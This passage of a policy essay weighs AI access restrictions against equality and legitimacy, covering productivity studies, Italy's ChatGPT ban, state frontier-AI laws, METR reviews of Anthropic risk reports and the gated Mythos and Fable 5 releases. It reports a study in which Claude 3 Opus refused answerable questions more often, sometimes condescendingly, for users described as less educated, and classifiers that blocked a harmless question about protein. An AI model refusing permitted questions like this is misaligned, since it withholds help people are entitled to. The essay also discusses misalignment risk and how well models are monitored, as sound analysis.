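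*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a wider review, supports this reading. It sorted studies by whether the task was simple or complex, based on how much knowledge and context it required, how clear its goal was, and how much its parts depended on one another. Novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, while results on complex tasks were mixed. Over 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so a count such as seven to three probably makes AI look more equalizing than it is across work as a whole.

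All of these results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. A better model makes fewer mistakes for the user to catch, which might help weaker users most. But Benzell and Myers show that improvement can also widen the gap again. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker hands a task to AI only if the AI is better at it. In the simplest case, output is the square root of the product of the worker's skills at the two tasks. Suppose the weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks, the stronger worker has a skill of 9 at both, and AI can do only the first task.

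| AI's skill at the first task | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | √(4 × 4) = 4 | √(9 × 9) = 9 | 5 |
| 9 | √(9 × 4) = 6 | √(9 × 9) = 9 | 3 |
| 36 | √(36 × 4) = 12 | √(36 × 9) = 18 | 6 |

At first, AI helps only the weaker worker, and the difference in output shrinks. Once the AI is better than both workers at the first task, both use it, and the difference grows again because the stronger worker is better at the second task and so gains more. The ratio of the stronger worker's output to the weaker worker's, using invented numbers, falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and then stays there. If AI also overtook both workers at the second task, their output would be equal. An experiment with one model therefore cannot show whether the next model will narrow the gap or widen it.

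A gap can also narrow without anyone at the bottom being better off. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, analysed 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. After ChatGPT appeared, advertised wages fell in the neighbourhoods whose jobs AI could most readily affect, which were mostly rich central districts with many graduates. They held roughly steady in neighbourhoods with little exposure to AI. Levelling of this kind gives a low-paid worker on the edge of the city no reason to object to a restriction on AI.

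### Who loses when access is limited

The Argentine figures also show how unequal access could widen the gap. If only the more-educated group had been given the assistant, its lead would have been 0.548 + 0.834 = 1.382 standard deviations, about two and a half times the gap with no AI and ten times the gap when both groups had it. This would be a serious harm even if AI helped everyone equally, because any useful tool widens a gap when only the people already ahead can use it. So a critic can defend much of the equalizer argument by showing that AI helps disadvantaged people and that restrictions shut them out in particular, without showing that it helps them most.

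The effect of a restriction depends on its kind. Limits based on price, country, credentials and topic each exclude different people, and some have nothing to do with safety.

Subscription fees exclude people with little money, but they are not safety restrictions and would remain if every safety restriction were lifted. Other obstacles also keep people from using AI before any safety rule applies. In the Argentine sample, 77% of the more-educated participants had used AI before, compared with 68% of the less-educated. Lack of interest does not explain the gap. When Cruces and colleagues offered people in the group without AI a chance to try the assistant at the end, about 62% accepted, with almost no difference by education. The true gap in use may be larger than nine percentage points, because the experiment required a personal computer, which excluded less-educated people slightly more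 often.

Country limits can shut out a whole population, regardless of individual intent. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2024 AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23 to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India, with Russia and China further behind. OpenAI and Anthropic block access from Russia and China, which may explain part of the lag, but local censorship also limits use, and many people there get around both with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. India's developers faced no such block and still used AI less than Americans, though they were catching up quickly. Country limits also track disadvantage poorly, because they treat a well-paid engineer in Shanghai and a village schoolteacher the same.

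Restrictions based on credentials come closest to what the second premise describes. Under the rules of OpenAI's security programme, a freelancer normally cannot get the loosest safeguards, which disadvantages people who lack standing rather than skill. Someone who wants to write attack code for a legitimate test is usually already a specialist, so we can learn little about what she loses from evidence that AI helps novices. Her complaint is that the rule treats her worse than an equally skilled person with an employer.

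A model may apply limits by topic unequally, even though they look like the most equal kind of limit because anyone who asks a forbidden question is supposed to get the same refusal. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, adding a short description of the person asking. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the person was described as less educated and not a native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no description. It withheld answers that it gave correctly to other users, and its refusals sometimes used mocking or condescending language. For less-educated users from Iran or Russia, the topics it avoided included anatomy and women's health as well as nuclear power, weapons and drugs.

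These refusals protected nobody, because the questions came from public tests and the model answered them for other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise in refusals, although all three models gave less accurate answers on at least one of the tests when the user seemed less educated. The models date from 2023 and 2024, the users were invented, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of them may have exaggerated stereotypes. The result shows that refusals can affect some users more than others without anyone planning it, but not that current models do this. A developer could check by sending the same requests with different user descriptions.

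Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the nearest thing to a real test of a blanket limit. The country's data protection authority blocked the service over privacy on 1 April 2023, and access returned late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the work of software developers in Italy with that of developers in Austria, France and Spain. The data covered more than 36,000 people over four working days before the ban and four after it.

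Less experienced developers produced more in the first two working days after the ban, although they should have suffered most if AI were an equalizer in this work. They were about 10% more likely to record any output on a given day, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced developers' overall output showed no clear change, but they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other routine tasks). Cruces and colleagues reverse this result, describing it as a gap that widened in favour of experienced developers after the ban.

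Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that early ChatGPT gave novices code with errors they could not easily spot, though they concede that it may only have distracted novices. The benefit of losing ChatGPT shrank within days. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, jumped after the ban, so some people kept their access, and GitHub's AI coding tool remained available throughout. Four days of data on a 2023 chatbot cannot show how banning a current model would affect beginners. But the episode is a reason not to assume that people who lose access to a tool are worse off, or that novices lose most.

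### Whether the safety gained is worth the loss

One objection to the equalizer argument is that if AI lets people do things that used to require training, it does so for attackers too. The public is protected from cyberattacks and biological weapons in large part because few people who want to cause harm know how. A model that could bring an untrained person close to the level of a trained one would weaken that protection. The stronger the evidence that AI can make up for a lack of training, the stronger the reason to restrict dangerous uses. Critics who reply that AI does little for unskilled attackers have to explain why it does so much for unskilled students and office workers.

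The critic could explain this by pointing out that the effect depends on the task. An attacker who has to judge uncertain advice or improvise may resemble the Kenyan shopkeeper more than the Argentine office worker. Growing a dangerous virus takes practical laboratory skill that an attacker can't copy from a chatbot's answer. Writing code to attack a known flaw is closer to the Argentine task, since the attacker can copy the program, run it and see whether it works. None of the productivity studies tested people trying to do harm, so they can support a suspicion about novice attackers but not an estimate of how much AI helps them.

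Concern for disadvantaged people can raise the standard a safety restriction must meet without making it impossible to meet. As an invented example, suppose a restriction costs a million legitimate users $5 each per year in lost usefulness, or $5 million in total, and the attack it guards against would cost $1 billion. The restriction is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of that attack by more than half a percentage point, because 0.5% of $1 billion is $5 million. Now suppose half of the users' loss falls on disadvantaged people, and a dollar they lose should count three times as much as a dollar lost by anyone else. The weighted loss is $2.5 million + 3 × $2.5 million = $10 million, so the restriction has to cut the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point.

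The same weighting must apply to the victims of an attack. If half of the $1 billion in harm would also fall on disadvantaged people, the weighted harm is $2 billion, and the required cut in risk goes back to half a percentage point. Such a split is quite likely in computer security, where a bank can pay people to watch its network at night but a rural clinic may have only one part-time technician. Poor people who lose access would also gain from the safety, as the clinic's patients would, though this is easy to miss when reading the third premise.

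### Resilience instead of restriction

Some critics accept that AI will help attackers and conclude that society should prepare for attacks rather than try to keep models from potential attackers. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington institute that studies international security, argues for this kind of resilience, meaning the ability of computer systems and institutions to withstand attacks and recover from them. Its main reason is that restrictions only work for a limited time. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. On that estimate, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos within about a year of its announcement, whatever Anthropic and the US government decide.

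The article therefore argues for putting money and attention into defences that work regardless of who has the model. Mythos is very good at finding software flaws, but people still have to write and install the patches, and they already struggle to keep up with the flaws reported to them. The article's proposals include faster patching, more staff and money where they are short, and systems that detect intruders by their unusual behaviour, even when nobody knew about the flaw. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening control over models.

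Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say that it "must become central". But they favour a broad portfolio of defences, which can include restrictions. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's capabilities. This means that many attackers may be slow to exploit a new model, but hospitals, water companies and town councils will also be slow to strengthen their defences. If defenders need a year and open models arrive in nine months, a restriction that delays the danger is more valuable, as long as defenders use the delay.

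The Stimson Center concedes something close to this when it allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The dispute is then largely about what happens during the delay. If software companies use six months to fix their most serious flaws, everyone can be safer when similar models become widely available, but if nobody fixes anything, the delay only postpones the attacks and people have gone without the model for no benefit. Those who defend a restriction as giving companies time for repairs should be able to show which repairs it has made possible. Critics of restrictions should likewise show that defences could be ready before the attackers are, which takes more than a proposal to spend more on patching.

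Resilience also matters for equality because it can protect people who have no access to the tools. When one of the companies admitted to Project Glasswing uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in a popular program, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who could never have used Mythos. But the clinic with one technician still has to install the update, and organisations that run old or unusual software may not get one, since the selected companies naturally start with their own products. Those organisations might benefit more from a defender's version of the tool than from a promise that others are using it on their behalf.

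The case for resilience is weaker outside computing. The Stimson Center's proposals all concern computer security, where a company can write one patch and send it to millions of machines. Protecting people from a new disease is slower and more expensive, and some will die before they are protected. A critic could reasonably prefer resilience to restriction for software flaws and still want models to refuse to help with biological weapons.

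### When only the most dangerous uses are restricted

The first premise may be true of ordinary models and ordinary work, as the Argentine experiment suggests for at least some tasks. In that experiment, GPT-4.1, a public model, helped people answer an email about a cafeteria. No restriction on attack programs or dangerous viruses would have prevented that. Even when a request trips one of the classifiers on Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the user gets an answer from Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, both of which are newer than GPT-4.1. If a restriction blocks only the dangerous uses, people with less skill, money or standing lose little that was helping them catch up, and the second premise fails.

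That defence covers only narrow restrictions. If a classifier mistakes a nursing student's question about toxins for a threat, it blocks an ordinary use, and whoever imposed the restriction has to count that loss along with the intended ones. Such mistakes may happen more often to people who write in imperfect English, as the refusals of Claude 3 Opus give some reason to fear. If they do, the equalizer argument applies directly. It would justify correcting the classifier, or giving those users a quick way to appeal, before it justified removing the restriction altogether.

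A gated release restricts much more, since it also withholds the model's help with mathematics, medicine and office work. People without access lose little while the best public model is nearly as good at those things. They lose more if a few chosen companies keep a much stronger model for years, since those companies would then be like the more-educated group in the example where only that group had AI. The developer could avoid most of this loss by releasing the model with its dangerous abilities blocked, if the block held. If determined users can get past it, the developer has to choose between a broad restriction that works and a narrow one that may not. The equalizer argument is a reason to accept somewhat more risk to keep the restriction narrow.

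Some people would lose out even under a perfectly narrow restriction. A freelance researcher who defends small charities against hackers needs exactly the uses that the restriction covers. She is not a novice whom AI would lift to an expert's level, and opening access to everyone for her sake would also open it to the attackers she works against. She can fairly demand that the developer judge her by the same criteria as a researcher at a large company, explain any refusal, and let her appeal it.

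## What makes a restriction legitimate

A freelance researcher who asks a developer to judge her by the same criteria as other applicants, explain its decision and allow an appeal is asking for a fair decision, which may still go against her. A rule that excludes her has normative legitimacy if the developer actually has the right to make and enforce it, and perceived legitimacy if she and the other people affected believe the developer has that right. A survey can measure this belief but can't determine whether it is correct.

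### A right to decide, and a belief in that right

People can be wrong about who has the right to make a decision, either by believing in a right that does not exist or by denying one that does. In 1959 Swiss men voted about two to one against letting women vote in federal elections. The referendum followed the constitution, and most of the men who voted presumably thought the decision was theirs to make, but women could not take part. In 1954 the US Supreme Court had both the legal power and good reasons to rule that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but about a hundred members of Congress signed a declaration calling the ruling an abuse of power.

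In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a belief, because he wanted to know why people obey their rulers. He thought this belief rested on long custom, a leader's personal gifts, or legality. Someone might accept Anthropic's limits because a statute allows them, or because she admires Dario Amodei, in which case she may change her mind if he leaves.

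Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) applied the idea to organisations. In his account, an organisation is legitimate if people generally see its conduct as proper by the standards of their society. They may do so because it serves their interests, because they approve of it morally, or because they take it for granted. An organisation can cultivate all of these attitudes. A developer that sets up an impressive ethics board with no power may gain perceived legitimacy, but the board does not strengthen its right to decide.

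The political theorist David Beetham objected to defining legitimacy as people's belief in it, because a government with good enough propaganda would then be legitimate. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) he asked whether the powerful follow established rules, whether beliefs they share with the people under them can justify those rules, and whether those people have shown their consent. Users of a chatbot show consent of a kind when they accept its terms of use, but that consent means little if every comparable service has the same terms.

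Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who wrote about the European Union, contrasted the legitimacy a decision gets from people's participation with the legitimacy it gets from its results. Developers usually defend their restrictions by results, such as attacks prevented, while critics complain that they had no say. If good results could substitute for participation, a developer with a strong safety record could almost fully answer that complaint.

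### Whether a good result makes up for an unequal hearing

Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, tested how the public sees this trade. In 2019 they surveyed more than 9,300 people in the UK, the United States and Germany. Each person read invented accounts of two decisions by the national parliament, one on tax cuts for hybrid car makers and one on limits on sugar in drinks. The accounts varied at random in whether parliament had invited equal numbers of business groups and "cause" groups (environmental or consumer organisations) to a hearing, more of one than the other, or neither. They also varied in what parliament decided, which groups got what they wanted, and how many members of the public agreed. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether the process was fair and democratic and took all relevant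 views into account.

Hearings that invited business groups and cause groups equally were rated most legitimate. The average rating was 0.95 points lower when neither kind of group was invited, 0.49 lower when more business groups were invited, and 0.33 lower when more cause groups were invited. Compared with inviting neither, a hearing with more business groups therefore gained about half as much legitimacy as an equal one, and a hearing with more cause groups gained about two thirds as much.

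Giving the under-represented cause groups the decision they wanted did not make up for the unequal hearing. When both cause and business groups got their way, a hearing dominated by business lowered the score by 0.50 points. When only the cause groups did, the drop was about 0.40, and the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. When only the business groups did, the drop was about 0.63.

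Participants also rated the process higher when they personally liked the decision. Each extra point of liking on a five-point scale went with a rating 0.16 points higher, or about 0.65 points from one end of the scale to the other. That is more than ratings fell when business dominated the hearing. Someone who gets the AI model she wants may therefore think well of a process that would have angered her if it had denied her access.

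Participants who thought business groups were richer and less representative of society than cause groups objected most to business dominance. Those who saw no such difference judged dominance by either kind of group almost alike. In AI, the sides are harder to label. A small developer and a market leader are both businesses but may want opposite rules. People might think a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety speaks for the public or for a few wealthy donors, and the experiment suggests that this belief would matter more than the label "nonprofit".

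The findings apply most directly to a legislature that holds hearings on an AI bill. They may also apply to a regulator, since Rasmussen and Reher cite a 2021 study by Beyers and Arras in which people considered EU agencies that consulted only business groups no more legitimate than agencies that consulted neither business nor consumer groups. A developer's decision about its own model is further from the experiment, because few people expect a company to hold hearings before it refuses a customer. Participants also knew exactly who had been invited, whereas a chatbot's users seldom know who was consulted. Rasmussen and Reher expect people to accept a decision more readily when they think the process is legitimate, but they measured how people rated the process, not whether they complied. Ratings also cannot establish that an unequal hearing is wrong, which requires an argument about what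 the restrictor owes the people it excludes.

### Five conditions for limiting access

Theories about governments apply only loosely to companies, since nobody is born a subject of OpenAI. But a developer that shuts people out of an important technology and says it does so for the public's sake is making the sort of claim these theories examine. Scharpf's concern with results supports asking what a restriction achieves and whether it still achieves it. His concern with participation supports giving excluded people a way to object. Weber and Beetham both point towards established rules and someone entitled to apply them. Together they support five conditions:

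1. The restriction serves a public purpose that outsiders can check.
2. Whoever decides has the authority to do so.
3. The criteria are public and apply to insiders as well as outsiders.
4. The people it excludes receive notice and can appeal.
5. Someone reviews it as the risks change.

People need to be able to check a restriction's public purpose because the developer is asking them to give something up in exchange for safety. They cannot judge the exchange without knowing whether the danger is real and whether the restriction reduces it. Checking matters most when the developer also profits from the restriction, as it may from a ban on distillation. The best objection is that some evidence has to stay secret, since convincing proof that a model can help make a virus more infectious might contain the instructions. That justifies keeping the details from the public, but not keeping them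 from cleared experts or hiding what kind of harm the developer tested for and who ran the test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a second reason for withholding some safety information, its commercial sensitivity. This reason is weaker because the secrecy protects the company rather than the public.

A company has a real claim to authority over who uses its product, because it may ordinarily choose its customers within the limits of discrimination law. For most products, nobody asks for further justification. The claim gets weaker as the product becomes harder to replace, and when the company says it is deciding for the public rather than for itself. A government's claim depends on the law, so an official who restricts a model without the legal power to do so may have less authority over it than the company that built it.

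Developers can object that they understand their models far better than legislators do. The philosopher David Estlund answers arguments of this kind in *Democratic Authority* (2008) by saying that knowing best does not make someone the boss. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat and still have no right to lock the patient's fridge. Urgency is a better reason than expertise for a developer to impose restrictions on its own. If it discovers on a Friday night that its model can shut down hospital computers, it would be reckless to wait for a statute. But urgency no longer justifies acting alone after a year, because the developer has had time to ask a legislature or an independent body to take over the decision.

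Public criteria let applicants check whether they qualify and let everyone else check whether the decision-maker treats applicants fairly. One objection is that attackers can also use the criteria to learn what to fake. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing what applicants must show while keeping secret how it detects forged documents.

How the criteria apply to insiders is less clear. If a model is too dangerous for a vetted researcher, the developer should be able to explain why its own staff and business partners may use it. It often can, since employees work under contract on monitored machines and somebody has to test the model. But if the contract and monitoring make access safe, an outsider who accepts both has a strong claim to the same access. Even when the same criteria apply to everyone, more insiders than outsiders may meet them.

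Notice and appeal matter because even accurate safeguards make many mistakes when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and its classifier catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so about 91% of the people it flags are innocent. Any search for something rare has this problem. An innocent user cannot correct the error if she does not know that the system has flagged her.

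A developer can tell users that they were blocked without revealing what triggered the block, and can keep the block in place while a person considers the appeal. These precautions matter because attackers also read notices and file appeals. Staff time is the larger problem. If each of those 1,000 innocent people appealed and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 500 hours. A large developer could manage that, but it would be a serious burden for a small one. A small developer could reasonably offer a simpler appeal, such as a second look by an employee who did not make the original decision.

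Restrictions need review because the case for them depends on what else is available. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping the older one closed prevents very little harm. OpenAI carried out reviews of this kind during its staged release of GPT-2. The objection is that each review gives a developer, its customers and its investors a chance to argue for looser limits. Critics say this has already happened to a limit that Anthropic placed on itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He may be right, but a developer that reviews its own rules will find it hard to prove that it changed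 them because the risks had changed rather than its interests. A fixed review date, published reasons and an outside reviewer would make such a change easier to trust.

### What three state laws require, and of whom

A developer can publish its criteria and set up an appeal by itself, but it cannot give itself a public mandate or an outside check. Three American states have begun to supply some of both. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the trade news site The Paypers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for such reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it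 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

New York's RAISE Act sets separate thresholds for the size of a model and the size of the company. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains, a frontier developer is anyone who has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The law doesn't cover companies that only build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have to publish a transparency report but are exempt from the additional duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that California's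 SB 53 uses the same $500 million threshold.

This threshold addresses the worry that safety rules will overburden small rivals. If the additional duties cost every company $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million but 10% for one earning $20 million. Exempting the smaller company removes most of the advantage a market leader could gain from this fixed cost. Critics who say these laws entrench the leaders therefore have to identify a different mechanism, such as customers requiring every supplier to follow the rules for large developers.

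A revenue test can miss dangerous models, because a company with little revenue can still build one. New York's earlier test covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That test would have covered a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell, which the revenue test exempts from the heavier duties. A developer that gives away open-weight models could also escape those duties. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales jump from $50 million to $5 billion during 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

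The same amendment cut New York's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the legislature's original requirements shrank under pressure from the technology industry. This is closer to companies weakening rules for themselves than to leading companies imposing rules on rivals.

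Anthropic's record on state AI laws shows that a company can support one and still try to replace it with a law that suits it better. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic later shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought parts of the draft were stronger than an existing federal proposal and parts were weaker, and he did not consider it clearly better than passing nothing.

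These laws come from elected legislatures, and in New York, according to the law firm Davis Polk, the attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce them. That gives the disclosure rules a mandate that no company policy has. But the duties described here are owed to the state and the general public. They do not specify whom a developer should admit to a gated model or give a rejected researcher an appeal.

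### Whether outsiders can check a safety claim

Published frameworks and audits are useful only if someone outside the company can tell whether its claims are true. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, tested this on Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

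Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the estimate for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but could not inspect the systems it described. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

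Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

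METR's review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a safety claim even with limited access. METR could not confirm the claim from the report alone, and public readers were in a worse position because they did not see examples that would have made them less confident in Anthropic's monitoring. A company that decides which evidence to publish can mislead readers without publishing anything false.

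Giving METR more access did not solve the problem of what gets published. Between August and October, METR separately assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and staff interviews that Anthropic provided. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of the August report described this acceleration. The public version described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private measures. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

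Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is partly about safety, since Anthropic wants the industry to slow down, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. Readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell how much of the redaction each reason explains. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on this access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

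Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases it marked. However, the study was about AI agents that might escape their developers' control, and companies may have fewer trade secrets to protect on that subject than on the speed of their research.

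Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of verification because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions, as scientists do, and to publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge the conclusions for themselves and spot an evaluator who was too friendly to a company. Her argument implies that, until there are shared standards, an auditor in Illinois may be able to establish that a developer followed its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough.

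Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they evaluate. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Amodei had compared the plan to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's admission of connections that might require an accountant to step aside: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

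METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But METR still lacks authority, since it can report a problem but cannot order Anthropic to fix it. A statute could give evaluators a right of access that no developer could revoke, and fund them through a levy on all large developers so that none depended on a single company's goodwill. The drawbacks are that each additional person who can see unreleased models or training methods might leak them, and each expert who moves to an evaluator leaves one fewer person building safeguards.

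So far METR has mostly checked claims that a risk is low, since a developer might understate a risk to keep working. A developer that closes a model to the public claims the risk is high, and could exaggerate it to impress investors or hide a shortage of computing power. To check that claim, an outsider would have to try the model on the dangerous task with its safeguards off, then compare the result with what people can already do using public models. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act commits its signatories to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards.

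Restricting access to a model also limits the evidence about its risks. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, which estimated a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate, criticising a staff survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion because, since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had tested the model and nobody had publicly reported that it could automate an important field of research. A restricted model has far fewer users who could supply such reports, so its developer has to give evaluators more access to compensate.

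## The restrictions on Claude Mythos and Fable 5

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic and the US government restricted the Claude Mythos models. Anthropic chose who could use them, limited what everyone else could ask, and concealed one of those limits from users. The government then barred foreigners from the models. These restrictions are easier than usual to compare because they applied to closely related models within three months.

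### Selected partners and a White House objection

Anthropic announced the first restriction on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its new model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic limited access to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised a public report within 90 days.

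Outsiders could partly check this purpose. Anthropic described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched. For each of many others, it published a cryptographic hash that would later let anyone confirm that Anthropic had not altered its account of the flaw. The selection was harder to check because the announcement described only generally who qualified. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme.

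Anthropic was clearly not reserving the model for its friends, since the partners included Google, a direct competitor, and Nvidia, whose chief executive is Anthropic's best-known accuser. But most of the named partners were already among the largest companies in technology, and a critic who worries about elite capture could object to that even if Anthropic chose them for good reasons.

Some independent observers accepted the restriction, including the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

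By the end of April, the White House had also rejected Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies to the 50 or so organisations already using Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The figure of 120 companies in some reports is the total the plan would have reached, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House reportedly objected because of concerns about security and computing power. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that talks about adding users were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

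The 70 companies had no published criteria to consult and no procedure for contesting the objection, which reached the public through anonymous officials. The government also had its own interest, since agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) were already using Mythos and would have had to share Anthropic's capacity with any new users.

### The voluntary order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the government a more formal role. It directed officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government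 to choose those partners. The 30 days would therefore come before even a limited release like Glasswing.

According to PBS, Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead in AI. The final order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. A White House post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding stated that the administration was not overseeing AI models, because that would be "government overreach".

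The order could help some of the people a gated release leaves out. It told the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But it set no public criteria for a trusted partner, and it created no rights enforceable against the government, so a hospital that officials passed over could not use the order to challenge them. Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so it did not have to exist when Anthropic released its next models a week later.

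### Fable 5's open limits and its hidden one

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had the same weights. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had extra safeguards. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said in its launch post that classifiers on Fable 5 would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. Flagged requests went to the older Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

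Anthropic admitted that these limits were too broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. For the time being, it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, although the same question soon worked normally.

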